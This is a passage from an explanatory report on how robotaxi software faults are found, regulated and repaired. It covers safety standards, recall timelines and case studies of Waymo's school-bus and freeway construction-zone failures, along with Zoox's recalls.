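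Simulation lets engineers create such combinations deliberately, for example by moving the pole or changing the manoeuvre. It also lets the car's actions affect what happens next. That would have mattered for the school-bus fault, in which cars stopped correctly but set off too early. A car with this fault would have passed a test that ended once it stopped. To find the fault, engineers would have needed a simulated bus that kept its stop arm out long enough for the car to start moving again. Waymo has not said whether its tests included one.

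Supervised driving can expose the software to scenes that nobody thought to simulate, but it is a slow way to find rare errors. If an error occurs on average once in 10 million miles, a million miles with safety drivers give only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

Companies also release software in stages, so that a few cars encounter any new fault before the whole fleet does. Waymo's release of August 20, 2025 reached most of its cars in mid-September, and the first event it later traced to the school-bus fault happened on September 22. The early stage therefore gave no warning, perhaps because few cars had the new version or schools had only recently reopened.

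### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones that tests or calculations can support. For the woman on the kerb, the broad claim might be that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out while the car still has room to stop. That depends on narrower claims about how soon the detector picks her up, how well calibrated the forecast is, when the planner slows the car and how hard the car can brake.

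Each claim in a safety case also depends on assumptions, which reviewers can check if they are written down. Waymo's specifications called for a hard road edge on the map near poles, but the alley in Phoenix probably had none. A safety case that relied on the map to keep cars away from poles would have been wrong there, even if its other evidence was good.

The method's weakness is that the company usually writes the argument and selects the evidence. A reviewer who sees only favourable tests may approve a well-organised case for an unsafe car.

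### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. A broken lidar falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. A working lidar whose detector misses a person in a dark coat falls under ISO 21448, which makes it the most relevant standard for detection and forecasting errors. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

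| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight, for whom the car reliably stops | A closed freeway lane, after cars have driven into one |
| Unknown | A strange vehicle that nobody included in a test but that the car would avoid | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before the collisions of December 2023 |

For known hazards, engineers change the system or restrict where it drives, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for unknown hazards using road tests, varied simulations and analysis of how the sensors and software could fail. The standard also requires evidence that the remaining unknown risk is low, which is difficult to provide because nobody can list the scenarios that are still unknown.

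A developer may know about a type of hazard without knowing which examples its software will fail to handle. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, had warned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo's later failures involved both. Better searches for unknown types of hazard would not have been enough to prevent those failures, because the company had already identified both types.

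### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. On perception, the developer has to consider sensor limits, unusual kinds of object, gaps in the training data and the ways a neural network can fail. Koopman, who has criticised Waymo over the school-bus violations, led the drafting of UL 4600.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether the safety case still holds once the cars are in service. For freeway driving, one indicator could be the number of cars that enter a closed lane per thousand closures they encounter. A rate above an agreed limit would require the company to re-examine its safety case. The standard leaves the choice of indicators and limits largely to the company.

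ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it turn safety goals for the whole car into requirements for each trained model, check that the training and test data cover the intended conditions, and keep monitoring the model after release. After the Zoox case involving a fallen scooter rider, for example, a developer might set a separate requirement for detecting people lying beside a stationary car and collect enough examples to test whether the model meets it.

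These standards mainly help reviewers ask better questions. None of them sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum forecasting error for robotaxis, and US federal law does not require companies to follow them.

### What government rules require

UN Regulation 157 is more specific, but it covers only Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane or change lanes on suitable roads. A system limited to 60 km/h (37 mph) must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. By the earlier formula, a car at that speed needs 28 metres to stop on a dry road, so it could still stop in time if detection came about one second late. For vehicles that cut in, the regulation compares the system with a model of a competent and careful driver. This indirectly tests forecasting, because the car has to recognise the other vehicle's movement early enough to brake.

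In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that would cover driverless cars and sent it to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, track and road tests, and reports of safety problems in service. It compares the ADS with a competent and careful human driver and sets no general limit on detection or forecasting errors. New UN regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not have bound any company by November 2026. The United States does not use the UN approval system.

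US companies certify their own vehicles, and no current federal standard tests whether an ADS detects people or forecasts their movement correctly. For now, NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects after they appear. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments, and a House bill introduced in 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require safety cases. NHTSA also aims to complete standards for the competence of automated vehicles before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

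California DMV regulations prohibit companies from deploying an autonomous vehicle on a public road until the department has approved their application. Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that new rules also let the department restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. These powers apply to the car's behaviour as a whole, so the department can keep a car off freeways without first establishing whether its detector or its planner is at fault.

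### How long repairs took

The table shows the number of days from the first known event until every affected car had the repair. Most dates come from filings by Waymo and Zoox. The dates for the hidden police officer case come from press accounts, mainly by AutoSpies.

| Fault | First known event | Repair on all cars | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car creeping out of a driveway (Zoox) | April 8, 2025 | April 17, 2025 | 9 |
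| Fallen scooter rider (Zoox) | May 8, 2025 | May 21, 2025 | 13 |
| Utility pole (Waymo) | May 21, 2024 | June 6, 2024 | 16 |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | June 20, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 25 |
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | December 11, 2023 | January 12, 2024 | 32 |
| School buses (Waymo) | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 |
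| Hidden police officer (Waymo) | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | 182 |
| Gates and chains (Waymo) | December 4, 2022 | December 26, 2024 | 753 |

Six of the nine repairs took less than two months. That is fast for the car industry, where owners often have to take a recalled vehicle to a dealer. But a completion date shows only that the company installed new software, and it is unclear whether the repairs for school buses and freeway construction zones worked.

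The count also starts when someone noticed the fault, which may be long after it entered the software. The pole recall covers software in use for up to 796 days before the collision, and the towed-pickup recall goes back 634 days. Waymo does not say whether the faults were present throughout. If they were, they went unnoticed in release checks and ordinary driving for far longer than they took to repair.

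Zoox gives the clearest public account of how a company checks a repair. After the Las Vegas crash, it found the root cause on April 11, wrote an update the same day and began testing it in simulation and on cars with safety drivers. The update passed safety clearance on April 15, according to Zoox's filing with NHTSA. In the fallen-rider case, Zoox spent up to a week on diagnosis, the update and tests, then up to five days on clearance. Neither filing gives the number of test scenes or the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether four days of testing was enough.

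Waymo was slow to act on its cars' collisions with gates and chains, possibly because none of them caused an injury. Waymo says it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. It improved the software over several releases and filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last update. Even without injuries, the failures posed a risk, because a car that hits a chain could also hit something more fragile behind it.

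Some filings lack the dates needed to calculate the time from incident to repair. In August 2026 the self-driving company Avride recalled 223 systems that could change lanes or veer without keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) gives a deadline of August 31 for the update but does not date any incident or state whether the cars failed to detect the other vehicles, misjudged their movement or planned badly.

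Waymo's flooding recall is absent from the table because the permanent repair was unfinished when the company filed.

### Closed freeway lanes: the April and May failures

On April 11, 2026 a Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. Five more cars made the same kind of mistake on April 19. Waymo says in its filing for recall 26E035 that the cars did not recognise the signs. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognise and respond to closures.

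These measures did not prevent a larger failure on May 18, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both, but did not say how many cars made each mistake.

Elliot Slade was riding to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said there were construction signs and lights, and that lanes were merging around them. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

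Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, still described the remedy as under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by June 29.

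The June update was meant to help Waymo's cars better recognise construction zones, give them higher priority and slow down whenever they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in those zones. At the same time, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

### The autumn failures and California's ban

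The next recorded event came just over three months after the cars returned to freeways. AutoSpies, summarising Waymo's filing for recall 26E086, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a different car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, dates these incidents to November 5 and 6. The recall filing dates its three events to November 9. Those events may involve a separate group of cars, or one of the dates may be wrong.

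On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May.

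Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, but said it would continue freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes this as the company's second freeway pause since the service began in 2025. Waymo's June filing also records the April restriction but does not describe its extent.

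Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19. It appears to cover the whole driverless fleet, including newer vehicles with Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles capable of freeway driving. Reuters reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy. A company spokesperson told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that this recall and another filed the same day were "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Filing a recall is routine, but a second one for such similar behaviour five months later is strong evidence that the first repair was inadequate.

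The reason the repair was inadequate is less clear. The June software may have failed on new arrangements of cones and signs, or a later update may have weakened it. The June recall also described the problem as "construction zones", while the November recall described it as closed lanes more generally. Software that looks for signs of construction could miss a lane that police or road crews have closed with little visible equipment. Whichever explanation is right, the tests Waymo used to approve the June repair did not adequately represent the closures its cars met in the autumn.

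The three months without a failure are weak evidence that the repair helped. Of the 24 events with reported dates or date ranges, 15 happened on just three days, because several cars met the same closure or similar ones. If a closure that the software can't handle appears once every two months on average, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no failures between June 25 and October 1 even if the repair had no effect.

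This clustering also affects what Waymo must prove. The DMV will keep the ban until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Passing 300 different closures without an error would support a failure rate below about 1% per closure, but passing the same closure 300 times would be much weaker evidence. The DMV has not announced how many closures it will require or what failure rate it will accept.

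### The second school-bus investigation

NHTSA doubted the school-bus remedy from the start. On November 24, 2025, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether the company had an appropriate software fix and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on December 5. It considered its recent updates sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

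BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin school officials counted at least five violations after the update, but some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. Missing software is less likely to explain the violations in January 2026, which include one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025. The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents, lists the query as RQ26006.

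The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most incidents came after it. The rollout ended 56 days after the first known event, and the query began 354 days after that. If the daily rate had stayed the same, about 86% of incidents would have come after the repair. If the repair had cut the rate by three-quarters, the share would still be about 61%, or slightly less allowing for the summer holidays. Changes in fleet size and in how carefully schools reported violations would also affect the share.

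The November 2025 software may also have fixed the original fault. The January 12 violation, for example, followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. Investigators would have to sort the later incidents by cause to find out whether the software worked as intended.

Children at a bus stop, however, face the same danger whatever the cause. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. That comparison helps estimate the risk, but it doesn't justify a car driving on early after it has correctly stopped for a bus.

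### What a remedy proves about the error

A software fix gives the best evidence about a fault when engineers can reproduce the failure, change the suspected cause, and show that the failure disappears in many variations of the scene. Zoox said, based on simulation, that its forecasting error occurred only above 40 mph, and other engineers could test that claim if they had the software. Zoox's filing is much less informative about the remedy, which it describes only as an update that addresses the issue.

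Evidence that a repair worked is weaker when a company changes several things at once. After the pole collision, Waymo changed both its software and its map. If no car has hit a pole since, the road edges added to the map could be the reason, and the perception system might still underestimate the harm a pole can do in an alley where the map is wrong.

Restricting where or when cars drive can prevent incidents even if nobody understands the error. Before it had a permanent repair, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit driving near possible floods. A drop in incidents under such limits would show only that fewer cars were reaching floodwater, not that a car would stop if it reached it.

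These limits also depend on predicting the danger. A company can reliably keep cars off every freeway, but it cannot always know which street will flood or where a fire will start. After the smoke incident in June, Zoox's interim remedy strengthened its existing measures for avoiding fire scenes, which had not kept its car away from that fire. Zoox therefore still needed the later software update, even if the avoidance measures improved.

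Human procedures can reduce harm while the software remains faulty. A remote assistant may guide a car out of a construction zone before it reaches the workers. But if the company counts only collisions, its record will improve even though its cars enter closed lanes as often as before. Human procedures can also fail, as they did with the wrong answer in Austin.

Waymo's June freeway remedy combined all these approaches, so even a long period without incidents would not have shown which part worked. Waymo could find out during its supervised freeway tests by switching off the planned-closure notices and remote assistance and driving past real closures with a specialist ready to brake. After each intervention, it could check whether the software had failed to detect the closure or had detected it and driven in anyway.
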